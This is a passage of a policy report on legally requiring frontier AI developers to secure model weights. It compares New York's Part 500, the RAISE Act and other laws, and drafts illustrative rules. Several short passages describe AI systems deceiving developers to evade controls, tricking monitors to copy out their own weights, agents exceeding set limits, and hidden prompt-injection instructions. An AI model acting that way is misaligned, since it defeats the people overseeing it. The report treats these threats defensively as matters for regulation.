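The fine is only part of what a violation costs, however. A breach also brings lawsuits, lost customers and expensive repairs, and DFS continues to supervise a bank for as long as it holds a New York license. An AI developer would want to keep its weights from competitors even without a legal penalty. These other consequences may explain why many firms take Part 500 seriously despite modest fines. But they give a developer reason to prevent only its own losses, so the penalty matters most for harm to others.

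The remedies in these cases may be a better starting point for AI security law than the fines. Healthplex had to let an independent auditor examine the control that failed, and the auto insurers had to review their exposed data. An order to close a security gap before releasing its next model could cost an AI developer more than any fine in the table, because even a short delay means lost sales. The order would also take effect while the model was still worth stealing.

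## What frontier AI laws already require and what New York could add

New York already has a law on the security of model weights. From January 1, 2027, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires every large frontier developer to publish a description of how it protects its unreleased weights, and to follow that description. A new unit of DFS, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will implement the law. But the Act sets no minimum level of protection, and it gives DFS much less power over an AI developer's security than Part 500 gives it over a bank's.

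The legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

### What a developer must publish about its weights

The final text (New York State Senate bill S8828) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, including how it secures its "unreleased model weights". The framework must address both theft and tampering, whether by hackers or dishonest employees.

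The Act does not define "unreleased". Most frontier developers let customers use a model over the internet while keeping its weights secret. Those weights are probably still unreleased, because the word describes the weights and not the model. But a developer could argue that the clause covers only models it hasn't launched. The clause also leaves out unauthorized access, so it might not cover an intruder who runs a model on the developer's computers without copying it.

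The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact details that would endanger its cybersecurity, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the unredacted version for five years. The Act doesn't require it to send the unredacted version to DIGIT. Under the earlier version of the Act, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have seen it, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

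A company that trains a frontier model but has $500 million or less in group revenue doesn't need a framework, so the Act requires nothing from it on weight security. It must still publish a basic report on each model and report critical safety incidents. But the Act's main penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general might have to rely on another law to act against a smaller developer that reported nothing.

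### Enforceable promises without a minimum

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that no employee can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval, while another promises "appropriate" limits on access. At each company, an engineer working alone copies the weights to a laptop to finish a test.

The Act requires more than disclosure, so the first developer violated it by breaking its own framework, even if its description was honest when published. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The second developer may well have done nothing wrong under the Act, although its weights were no safer. A requirement to use a specific control would have applied to both developers.

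The Act therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, though some provisions discourage this. A framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", and the attorney general can penalize a failure to publish a compliant document. California has also required frameworks since January 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks required by the two laws identical. A developer that weakened its promises before the New York law took effect would therefore be doing so in public. But the embarrassment would do little to deter it if most of its competitors were equally vague.

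The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This resembles Part 500's rule against false certifications, but the Act does not require any executive to make a yearly statement of compliance.

DFS would also have a smaller role in enforcement. The superintendent sets penalties under Part 500, but under the RAISE Act the attorney general has to sue for them. The maximum is $3 million, which is less than the largest developers' hourly revenue. DIGIT can impose a penalty itself only for problems with the disclosure statement in which each large developer must list its owners and contacts. That penalty is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs.

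A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. That makes the statement a little like a license, but the Act doesn't let DIGIT reject or revoke one because the developer's security is poor.

### A theft that has hurt nobody

If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's newest weights in February 2027 and the developer found out in April, the developer probably wouldn't have to tell DIGIT unless the theft had hurt someone. The Act treats unauthorized access to weights, or their theft or alteration, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

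The other kinds of critical safety incident wouldn't normally cover this theft either. They are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception category requires no injury, so a developer might have to report a model that tricked its monitoring software and copied out its own weights, but not a spy's theft of the same files.

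Waiting to report a theft until someone is hurt defeats much of the purpose of a notice. The government could use an early report to warn other developers whom the same thieves might be targeting. After someone is hurt, the developer may be unable to tell that the attacker used its model.

Part 500 doesn't make notice depend on physical injury, although its definition of an incident could also miss a quiet copying of weights.

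The RAISE Act's notice rule is better than the financial regulation's in one respect. Both allow 72 hours, but a bank's deadline starts only when it determines that an incident occurred. An AI developer's deadline can also start when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off a determination. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. This notice doesn't replace the report to DIGIT, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas cualquier* (2026) explains.

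### Comparing the laws with Part 500

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the model for New York's final RAISE Act. Illinois's SB 315, like the RAISE Act, takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes SB 315's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance.

The European Union has gone further on security. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory decides which attackers its defenses should stop, including outside criminals and insiders. It then adopts a list of security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same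 objectives. The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, strict limits on who can access the weights, and precautions against insiders.

This is close to Part 500's combination of a risk-based program, named controls and substitutes for those controls. The main difference is that a company can refuse to sign the Code, but it must then show in some other way that its security is adequate.

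In the table, the Illinois column follows The Paypers, and a dash marks a point on which its short summary gives no detail.

| | Part 500 | RAISE Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Security program based on a risk assessment | Published framework; the developer decides how strict | Same as RAISE | Similar framework | Framework with a stated security goal, sent to the EU's AI Office |
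| Named controls | Yes, some with substitutes | None | None | – | Yes, with equivalent alternatives |
| Certification | Yearly, signed by the top executive and the CISO | None | None | – | None signed by executives |
| Audit | Independent audits for Class A companies | None; the framework describes any use of outside assessors | Same as RAISE | Independent compliance audits | Security testing, with outside reviewers in some cases |
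| Incident notice | 72 hours; no injury needed | 72 hours; theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury | 15 days; same injury test | – | 5 days for a serious security breach, including theft of weights |
| Penalties | Set by the superintendent under financial statutes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | – | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

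New York and California leave the choice of controls to the developer. Illinois's audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But if auditors test only whether the developer kept its promises, they will have little to test when those promises are vague. Audits would be more useful in a state that also required minimum controls.

### Two earlier bills that asked for more

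California came close to adopting a law much more like Part 500. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before they began training a covered model. Those protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including sophisticated attackers. Developers would also have needed a written safety and security protocol, a yearly independent audit and a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. They would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including the theft of weights.

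The bill had most of the parts of New York's financial rule, but the only specific security control it required was the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection is weaker for the theft of weights, because a developer can't control where a thief uses a stolen model.

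New York's June 2025 bill was weaker than SB 1047 but stronger than the final Act. Its safety and security protocol had to describe "reasonable" protections against unauthorized access, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A court could have held a developer to that standard even if the developer had promised very little. The protocol also had to name the senior staff responsible for compliance and be specific enough for someone to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. A promise of "appropriate" limits on access would probably have been too vague.

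The bill counted theft of model weights and unauthorized access to them as safety incidents, the National Law Review reports. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt first. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. The bill also banned the release of unsafe models. Edwards (2026) cites this ban in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* as an example of what the state lost when Hochul succeeded in "watering down" the law.

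Losing the word "reasonable" matters a great deal for security, because it was the only minimum the bill had. Some lawyers see less of a change, which is fair as a description of the paperwork. One said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the old protocol and the new framework are conceptually similar, though the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk.

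Hochul gave a different reason for the rewrite. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Naming specific controls would have addressed that objection better than deleting the duty did. The rewrite also aligned New York's law with California's, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed this as a step toward reducing "patchwork policy".

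### Whether DFS could write a Part 500 for AI developers

DFS can't regulate an AI developer's weights under the general powers it used for Part 500, because those powers apply only to companies that need a financial license. It would have to rely on section 1429 of the RAISE Act.

Section 1429 authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency, such as requirements on information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and the transmission of frameworks to DIGIT.

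A supporter of security minimums would start with the power to implement the Act. The Act requires a developer to implement a framework that includes practices "to secure" its weights. An ineffective practice doesn't secure them, so DIGIT could arguably define the minimum that does. The legislature's findings also support this argument, since they state that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Lawmakers also put the new office inside DFS, presumably knowing how DFS had used broad rulemaking powers before. Jones Walker contrasts this with California, which gave the job to its Office of Emergency Services, and notes DFS's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement.

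The arguments on the other side are stronger. The Act requires a developer to describe and follow its own practices, so an order to encrypt weights would add a duty instead of implementing one. If the general power already allowed new duties, the legislature would have had little need to mention additional reporting separately. The words "including but not limited to" before the examples only extend the kinds of reporting that DIGIT may require.

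The penalty section lets the attorney general sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. It doesn't list breaking a DIGIT security rule. A reporting rule would still fit, because breaking it would usually mean failing to publish or send a required document, but breaking a rule on encryption would carry no obvious penalty.

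The Act's history may be the biggest obstacle. The legislature passed a bill that required reasonable cybersecurity protections, then repealed it and enacted a law without that requirement. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health agency's limits on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A developer could argue that DIGIT would be going further than the health agency did, by restoring a duty that lawmakers had removed.

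A rule that ordered developers to use certain controls would therefore probably lose in court. A rule that required information would be much safer legally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Hochul's signing memo described frameworks with "standardized criteria". The legislature's findings also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". DIGIT could require each large developer to send it an unredacted framework and fill in a form that lists important controls, explaining any it doesn't use. A developer could still comply while leaving its weights unencrypted, but it would have to tell DIGIT.

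DIGIT might also require notice of thefts that haven't hurt anyone. This requirement would be riskier, because a developer could object that it rewrites the Act's definition of a critical safety incident.

Before collecting unredacted frameworks, DIGIT should check that it can keep them secret. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law, but the exemption doesn't mention frameworks. DIGIT might have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. An amendment to the Act could remove most of the legal doubt by settling whether frameworks are exempt, authorizing minimum controls and setting penalties for violating them.

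### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It also created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The White House had not softened its position by September 2026, when an official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

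The order doesn't cancel the RAISE Act, because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress had not acted when Edwards wrote in September. If it does, a federal law that sets a minimum could leave room for stricter state rules, but one that bars states from regulating frontier models would probably end both the requirement to publish frameworks and any security minimum.

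The Act makes one allowance for federal action, which covers incident reporting but not frameworks. DIGIT may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to New York's, but the developer must still send DIGIT a copy of each report.

Security minimums would be less open to a free speech challenge than New York's current publication requirements, because a rule on how a company stores its files regulates conduct. A challenger could still argue that New York was controlling data centers in other states. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, but that probably includes every major commercial model. The Supreme Court made challenges over a law's out-of-state effects harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mainly affected farms elsewhere.

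### DIGIT's first weeks and the governor's plans

DIGIT was still hiring as its deadlines approached. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026. Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, will run the Act's rollout as deputy director. DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on it, and more full-time staff were due to join, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

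The registration portal opened on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. DFS has also issued guidance on the quarterly summaries they must file about catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the deadline as 30 days after the quarter ends, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

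DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules by late November. The National Law Review's compliance guide covers the portal, the guidance and the new enforcement unit but mentions no proposed regulation. New York agencies publish proposed rules in the State Register, which a developer should check before assuming there are none.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. The center's staff may not be able to judge how well a developer protects its weights. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that they can study only what companies disclose publicly, and companies may redact the security details from their frameworks.

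Hochul has said several times that she wants to go further. In September she raised the possibility of an AI "kill switch", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. A kill switch would do little to stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

Governor Hochul is also wary of uniform requirements. On November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have made every generative AI system warn users that its output may be inaccurate. She called it "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and cited constitutional problems, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). A short list of controls for a few very large developers would be easier to defend than a warning on every AI product, especially if it allowed substitute controls.

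Four days after the veto, Hochul said she would include a package of AI proposals in her January 2027 State of the State agenda (Clark, 2026, *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda*). That package could include an amendment on model weight security. DIGIT's first yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act, isn't due until January 2028.

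## Drafting a model-weight security rule on the New York pattern

A rule for model weights could keep the main parts of Part 500 and change what each requires. The clauses below illustrate such a rule in plain words, and no agency or legislator has proposed them. In New York they would probably need a new statute, because DIGIT does not currently seem to have the power to order specific controls.

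A drafter can name a specific control, require a result and let the developer choose how to achieve it, or leave the matter to the developer's risk assessment. Naming a control makes sense when experts agree on it and it is unlikely to become outdated soon. Requiring a result works when someone can measure it. Everything else can go in the risk assessment, where the regulator can at least ask questions about it.

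### Defining the protected weights

Part 500 would probably cover model weights as business information, but only because their theft would harm the developer. If a developer is about to replace a model with a better one, losing the old weights might barely harm its business. It could then argue that they no longer meet the regulation's definition, even though a thief could still use them to help make a weapon.

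The RAISE Act has better language to borrow. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the storage of a model, which is useful because thieves take weights from storage. Under the text from the New York State Senate, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

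But the Act counts an incident only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a foreign agency stole a model and closely supervised it during a cyberattack, the attack might not count. The draft therefore keeps the Act's thresholds for harm and drops its list of incidents.

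> A developer must protect the weights of any frontier model whose theft could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The duty begins before training and ends when the developer publishes the weights or destroys the last copy. It covers every copy, including backups, partial or compressed copies, and retired versions, as well as the keys that decrypt them.

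A developer shouldn't be able to avoid the duty by delaying tests of a model's capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rule could require the same caution by treating every new frontier model as covered until the developer shows otherwise.

The definition leaves out the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across source code, messages and people's heads, and that an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Many of the controls below work only because weights are large files in known places. Protecting that knowledge would require separate duties.

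### Deciding which attackers to plan for

Part 500 lets each bank decide which threats matter most. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) gives a good reason not to do the same for AI developers. Flexible frameworks let organizations reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. That is reasonable when an organization mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a breach would harm the public.

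RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, commercial security software |
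| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted ways to use them, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defense |

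A law shouldn't simply order developers to "meet SL3". RAND offered the levels as benchmarks, and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

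The levels are still a good way to decide what a rule should demand now and what it should only make developers plan for.

> The developer must assess, at least once a year and before training a substantially more capable model, how a criminal group, an employee, a supplier, a foreign intelligence service or an AI system on its own network could obtain protected weights. It must record every risk it accepts, the reason, and the person accountable. The developer must maintain defenses that would probably stop a criminal group or an employee acting alone. It must also have a plan, with dates, for defending the weights against a foreign intelligence service.

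The present-day duty is roughly SL3, and there is some evidence that a large developer can meet it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. When it rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it said the standard behind those controls had proved feasible. These are the company's own claims, and its standard isn't identical to RAND's. In 2025, Anthropic still listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it needed to handle better.

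It is harder to write a rule for defending against state attackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 the group published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with advice from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work, and up to $1 billion for the operation.

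The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff programs that take years to prepare, because a developer can't add these quickly once the threat becomes urgent. This lead time is the reason to require a dated plan today. Executives can certify that they signed the lease on an isolated facility by the date in the plan. Requiring them to certify that no state can steal their weights would make no sense, since they couldn't know it.

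New York also can't supply everything such a plan would need. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks are good enough for SL5 or whether developers need the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. A state regulator could ask developers to report where they are stuck, but it can't give their employees federal security clearances.

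### Sorting the controls

| Control | Where it goes in the rule | Substitute allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| A register of every copy, with none on laptops | Named | No |
| Encryption of weights in storage and on every network, including internal ones | Named | Yes |
| Logins that resist phishing for everyone who can reach the weights | Named | Yes |
| Two people to approve copying weights or changing the code that guards them | Named | No |
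| Only approved software on machines that hold weights | Named | Yes |
| Stopping a transfer before a usable copy leaves | Required result | Not needed |
| How many people have each kind of access | Risk assessment, with a written limit | Not needed |
| Staff vetting and the size of the security team | Risk assessment | Not needed |
| Chips that protect weights during computation | Risk assessment for now | Not needed |
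| Screening outside data for hidden attacks on AI systems | Risk assessment for now | Not needed |

Developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. That is a reason to put the ban on laptop copies into law, even though it may seem obvious and RAND includes it at SL2, its second-lowest level. Any developer that found the ban burdensome would probably have more serious problems, and a regulator could easily check compliance.

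Unlike Part 500, the draft requires encryption on internal networks too, because weights travel between machines inside a data center, where an intruder could intercept them.

A chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so RAND's experts strongly favored "confidential computing", in which hardware keeps the rest of the machine from reading them. In mid-2024, RAND thought the technology was not ready for full use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, they wrote that some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the computer's main processor, and that chip makers' security designs didn't cover physical attacks. If a law required confidential computing now, some developers might have nothing suitable to buy. The regulator should reconsider every year whether to require it.

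Requiring two people to approve access to the weights is the most important addition against insiders. Part 500 does not require a second person to approve anything, so an engineer whose job involves the weights would pass the login check and the encryption software would unlock the files. RAND recommends approval by several people at SL3, Thiergart and colleagues require two, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it already required two for access to weights.

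The requirement for a second approval should have one exception. According to the federal security catalog that Thiergart and colleagues build on, waiting for that approval can be risky when someone must act immediately. The draft therefore lets one person cut off access or shut down a machine alone, since neither step can help a thief copy anything.

RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits how many people have access to the weights. It allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless the total number with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such cuts were unnecessary or impractical. Legislators don't have good evidence for picking a number, so a law could instead require each developer to set its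 own limits, justify them and report whether it kept to them.

Vetting belongs in the risk assessment for similar reasons. RAND suggests screening people with access every six months, and Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of checks, with interviews of employees and their references in the top tier. A developer should at least make it easy to report worrying behavior, which costs less than vetting and may help a lot. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed such behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

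> A developer must keep a register of all protected weights, keep them off personal devices, and encrypt them in storage and on every network. The machines that hold the weights must run only approved software. Everyone with access to the weights must use a login that resists phishing. Two people must approve every copy of the weights and every change to the code that guards them. One person may cut off access in an emergency.

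### AI agents and service accounts

The authentication duty in section 500.12 applies to "any individual", which doesn't include an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software). An agent often works through a service account, a login meant for programs.

Part 500's duty to monitor "authorized users" may not cover AI agents either. The definition of an authorized user includes any "employee, contractor, agent or other person", so "agent" here means a person or company acting for the firm.

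The regulation's limits on privileged accounts apply to service accounts that can perform security functions. But an account that can only read a model weight file would not be privileged, even though read access is enough to steal the weights.

An agent can also use an employee's login. Suppose a researcher logs in with a hardware key, starts an agent and leaves. The company has met the authentication requirement, but the key proves only that the researcher was there at the start. RAND's SL2 benchmark partly solves this by requiring people to use the key again for a sensitive action if more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. The agent would then have to wait for the researcher to return before taking a sensitive action.

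This gap would have seemed theoretical when DFS wrote the rule, but in 2026 developers disclosed incidents in which their own AI agents had gone beyond the limits set for them. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, though the first version of their standard has no measures specific to it. The standard does keep agents away from the weights by confining experiments that AI models write and run to isolated environments on a separate part of the network, and by allowing only tested and signed code to run where the weights are.

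> Each AI agent must have its own account, an employee responsible for it, and credentials that expire when its task ends. An agent may not read protected weights directly unless two people have approved the task. No agent may approve a request or count as one of the two people.

Without the last sentence, a single employee could meet the two-person requirement by asking an agent to click "approve".

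Outsiders may also be able to steer an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file it reads. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but they say detecting such attacks reliably is an unsolved research problem. A rule can therefore require developers to assess this risk, but it can't sensibly require them to catch every attack.

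### Measuring how fast a copy could leave

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so big. A thief would need about 4.4 hours to copy two terabytes of weights at 1 gigabit per second, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic for this reason. It eventually aims to set the limit so low that a thief who had broken through its other defenses would still have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed.

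Those times are too long, because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with each weight cut to 4 bits, which would shrink a file stored at 16 bits to a quarter of its size. Part of a model may also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the stored size, or 200 gigabytes here.

If the rule set a maximum output speed, a popular chatbot could exceed it through normal use. RAND's SL4 benchmark sets a similar limit by capping yearly output at a share of the size of the weights, for example 5%. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second. A chatbot that sent customers a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at roughly four bytes each, would need 32 megabits per second for the text alone. This may be why some of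 RAND's experts thought rate limits were incredibly useful while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

The rule can avoid that dispute by limiting the amount a thief can get. That amount equals the speed of the connection multiplied by the time the developer takes to notice and stop the transfer, so the developer can comply by slowing the connection, responding faster, or doing both. The last column of the table shows how much time the developer would have to stop the theft before half of the 200 gigabytes left.

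| Outgoing limit | Time for all 2 terabytes | Time for a usable 200 gigabytes | Time to notice and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 50 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 8.9 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 44 hours | 22 hours |

> The developer must be able to stop an unauthorized transfer before half of a usable copy has left. A usable copy is one-tenth of the stored size of the weights, or less if evidence shows that a smaller amount is usable. The developer must test this at least twice a year by trying to get dummy files out by every available route, both quickly and slowly. Testers must assume the intruder has disabled the usual monitoring software.

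The slow tests matter because a patient thief could hide stolen data in normal traffic. If the thief used 1% of the chatbot's 32 megabits per second, sending out half of a usable copy would take about 29 days. The developer would have that long to notice, but its alarms for sudden large transfers would probably never go off.

"Every available route" includes employees, who could carry a 200-gigabyte copy out of the building on a memory card. A limit on network traffic wouldn't prevent that. Several people could also combine small amounts. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 researchers each have a quota of 1 gigabyte of output per month. One researcher would need almost 17 years to take 200 gigabytes, but 50 could do it in four months. The developer therefore has to monitor the combined output of all accounts as well as the output of each one.

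The draft has one weakness compared with a physical cap on outgoing data, which Thiergart and colleagues want because it still works when nobody notices the theft. A developer with a very fast connection and a very fast alarm could pass the draft's test while depending completely on the alarm. The assumption that the intruder has disabled the usual monitoring should lead most developers to use a cap as well, but a stricter drafter could require one and let each developer choose the speed.

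### Exceptions, certification and audit

Part 500 applies a different test to each kind of substitute control. The draft uses one strict test for all of them.

> The CISO may approve a substitute in writing only if the named control is infeasible and the substitute is at least as secure. The approval lasts six months. The developer must notify the regulator of each approval within 30 days.

The shorter period reflects how quickly developers replace their models and equipment. An AI regulator would receive few enough notices to read them all. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives users full access to the weights, so researchers would probably ask for exceptions early. The CISO might let them use such software in a room with no outside connections, where nobody may bring in a phone or a storage device.

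The certification should come every year, as it does under Part 500, and also whenever a new model becomes valuable enough to steal. Waiting for the public release would be too late. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to increasingly do research inside the company that built them.

> The chief executive and the CISO must sign a certification every year, and also before the developer releases a new protected model or begins to use it extensively inside the company. The certification must state how many people and service accounts can reach the weights, the result of the latest transfer tests, every substitute in use, and any missed date in the plan for defending against state attackers. If the developer has not materially complied, both officers must sign an acknowledgment that lists each failure and the date by which the developer will fix it.

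The regulator would learn more from these facts than from a bare statement of compliance. The facts would also help a thief, so the filing should be confidential.

Part 500 allows a company's own employees to conduct the audit and lets the company's risk assessment shape the work. RAND's SL3 benchmark describes a much tougher review by a well-funded outside team of skilled attackers who receive the system's design, its code and an employee's login. The login lets the team test what a dishonest employee could do.

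> Each year an outside team must try to take protected weights, starting once from outside the network and once with an employee's login. The team must also check a sample of the evidence for the yearly certification before the executives sign it, and send its findings to the developer's board and the regulator.

### Applying the draft to an invented developer

Hollin is an invented company with 1,800 employees, $3 billion in yearly revenue and one frontier model, whose weights take up 2 terabytes. It keeps them in a rented data center with an outgoing connection of 1 gigabit per second. Its chatbot needs 32 megabits per second of that capacity. The company has 45 security staff. Hollin lets 640 employees and 30 service accounts read the weights, and 12 of those accounts run AI agents.

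Hollin starts by reviewing the 640 employees and finds that 500 of them only ask the model questions, so they don't need to read the weights. Of the rest, 90 run experiments that could work through a system with limited output, 35 need direct access, and 15 make copies when Hollin sets up new machines. Hollin adopts 90, 35 and 15 as its limits for those three groups. These happen to fall within RAND's limits, which would help if an examiner questioned them.

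Hollin then reviews the 12 agents. Nine need only the model's answers, so Hollin moves them to a part of the network that can't reach the weights. The other three help tune the model. Hollin gives each of these its own short-lived credentials, makes an employee responsible for it, and requires two people to approve each task.

In the fast transfer test, Hollin's staff take three hours to notice the dummy file and stop the transfer. At 1 gigabit per second, 1.35 terabytes leave in that time, more than 13 times the 100 gigabytes the draft allows. Hollin could try to cut its response time to 13 minutes, but it chooses to cap the connection at 50 megabits per second, which leaves enough bandwidth for the chatbot. A thief would then get 67.5 gigabytes in three hours, so Hollin passes.

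Hollin fails the slow test. Testers hide data in 1% of the chatbot's traffic and take about 138 gigabytes over 40 days without setting off an alarm. Hollin responds by comparing the data that leaves each week with the text its customers received. A developer that had only installed the speed limit might never have found this problem.

The size of the security team is a matter of judgment. RAND's SL3 benchmark is 5% of all employees or about two dozen people, whichever is more, so Hollin would need 90 and has 45. The draft doesn't make this a violation, but Hollin's board would have to explain why 45 are enough, which would be difficult given the failed tests. If Hollin had only 60 employees, RAND's minimum would be 40% of its staff. A fixed ratio would therefore be a poor legal requirement, although a company that small would still owe every other duty in the draft if its weights were just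 as dangerous.

The data center will take longest to fix. Hollin's lease runs to 2029, and the landlord's technicians can enter the room where the weights are. For now, Hollin can put its machines in a locked enclosure with its own guards. In its plan for defending against state attackers, Hollin has to say where the weights will go when the lease ends. If they will go to a new isolated building, Hollin probably needs to start on it soon.

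Suppose the draft took effect on January 1 and Hollin capped its connection on June 1. For five months, a thief could have taken a usable copy in less than half an hour. Hollin's executives could not reasonably call that material compliance, so the following April they would have to sign the acknowledgment of noncompliance.

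## Whether the hybrid suits frontier developers better than mandates or disclosure

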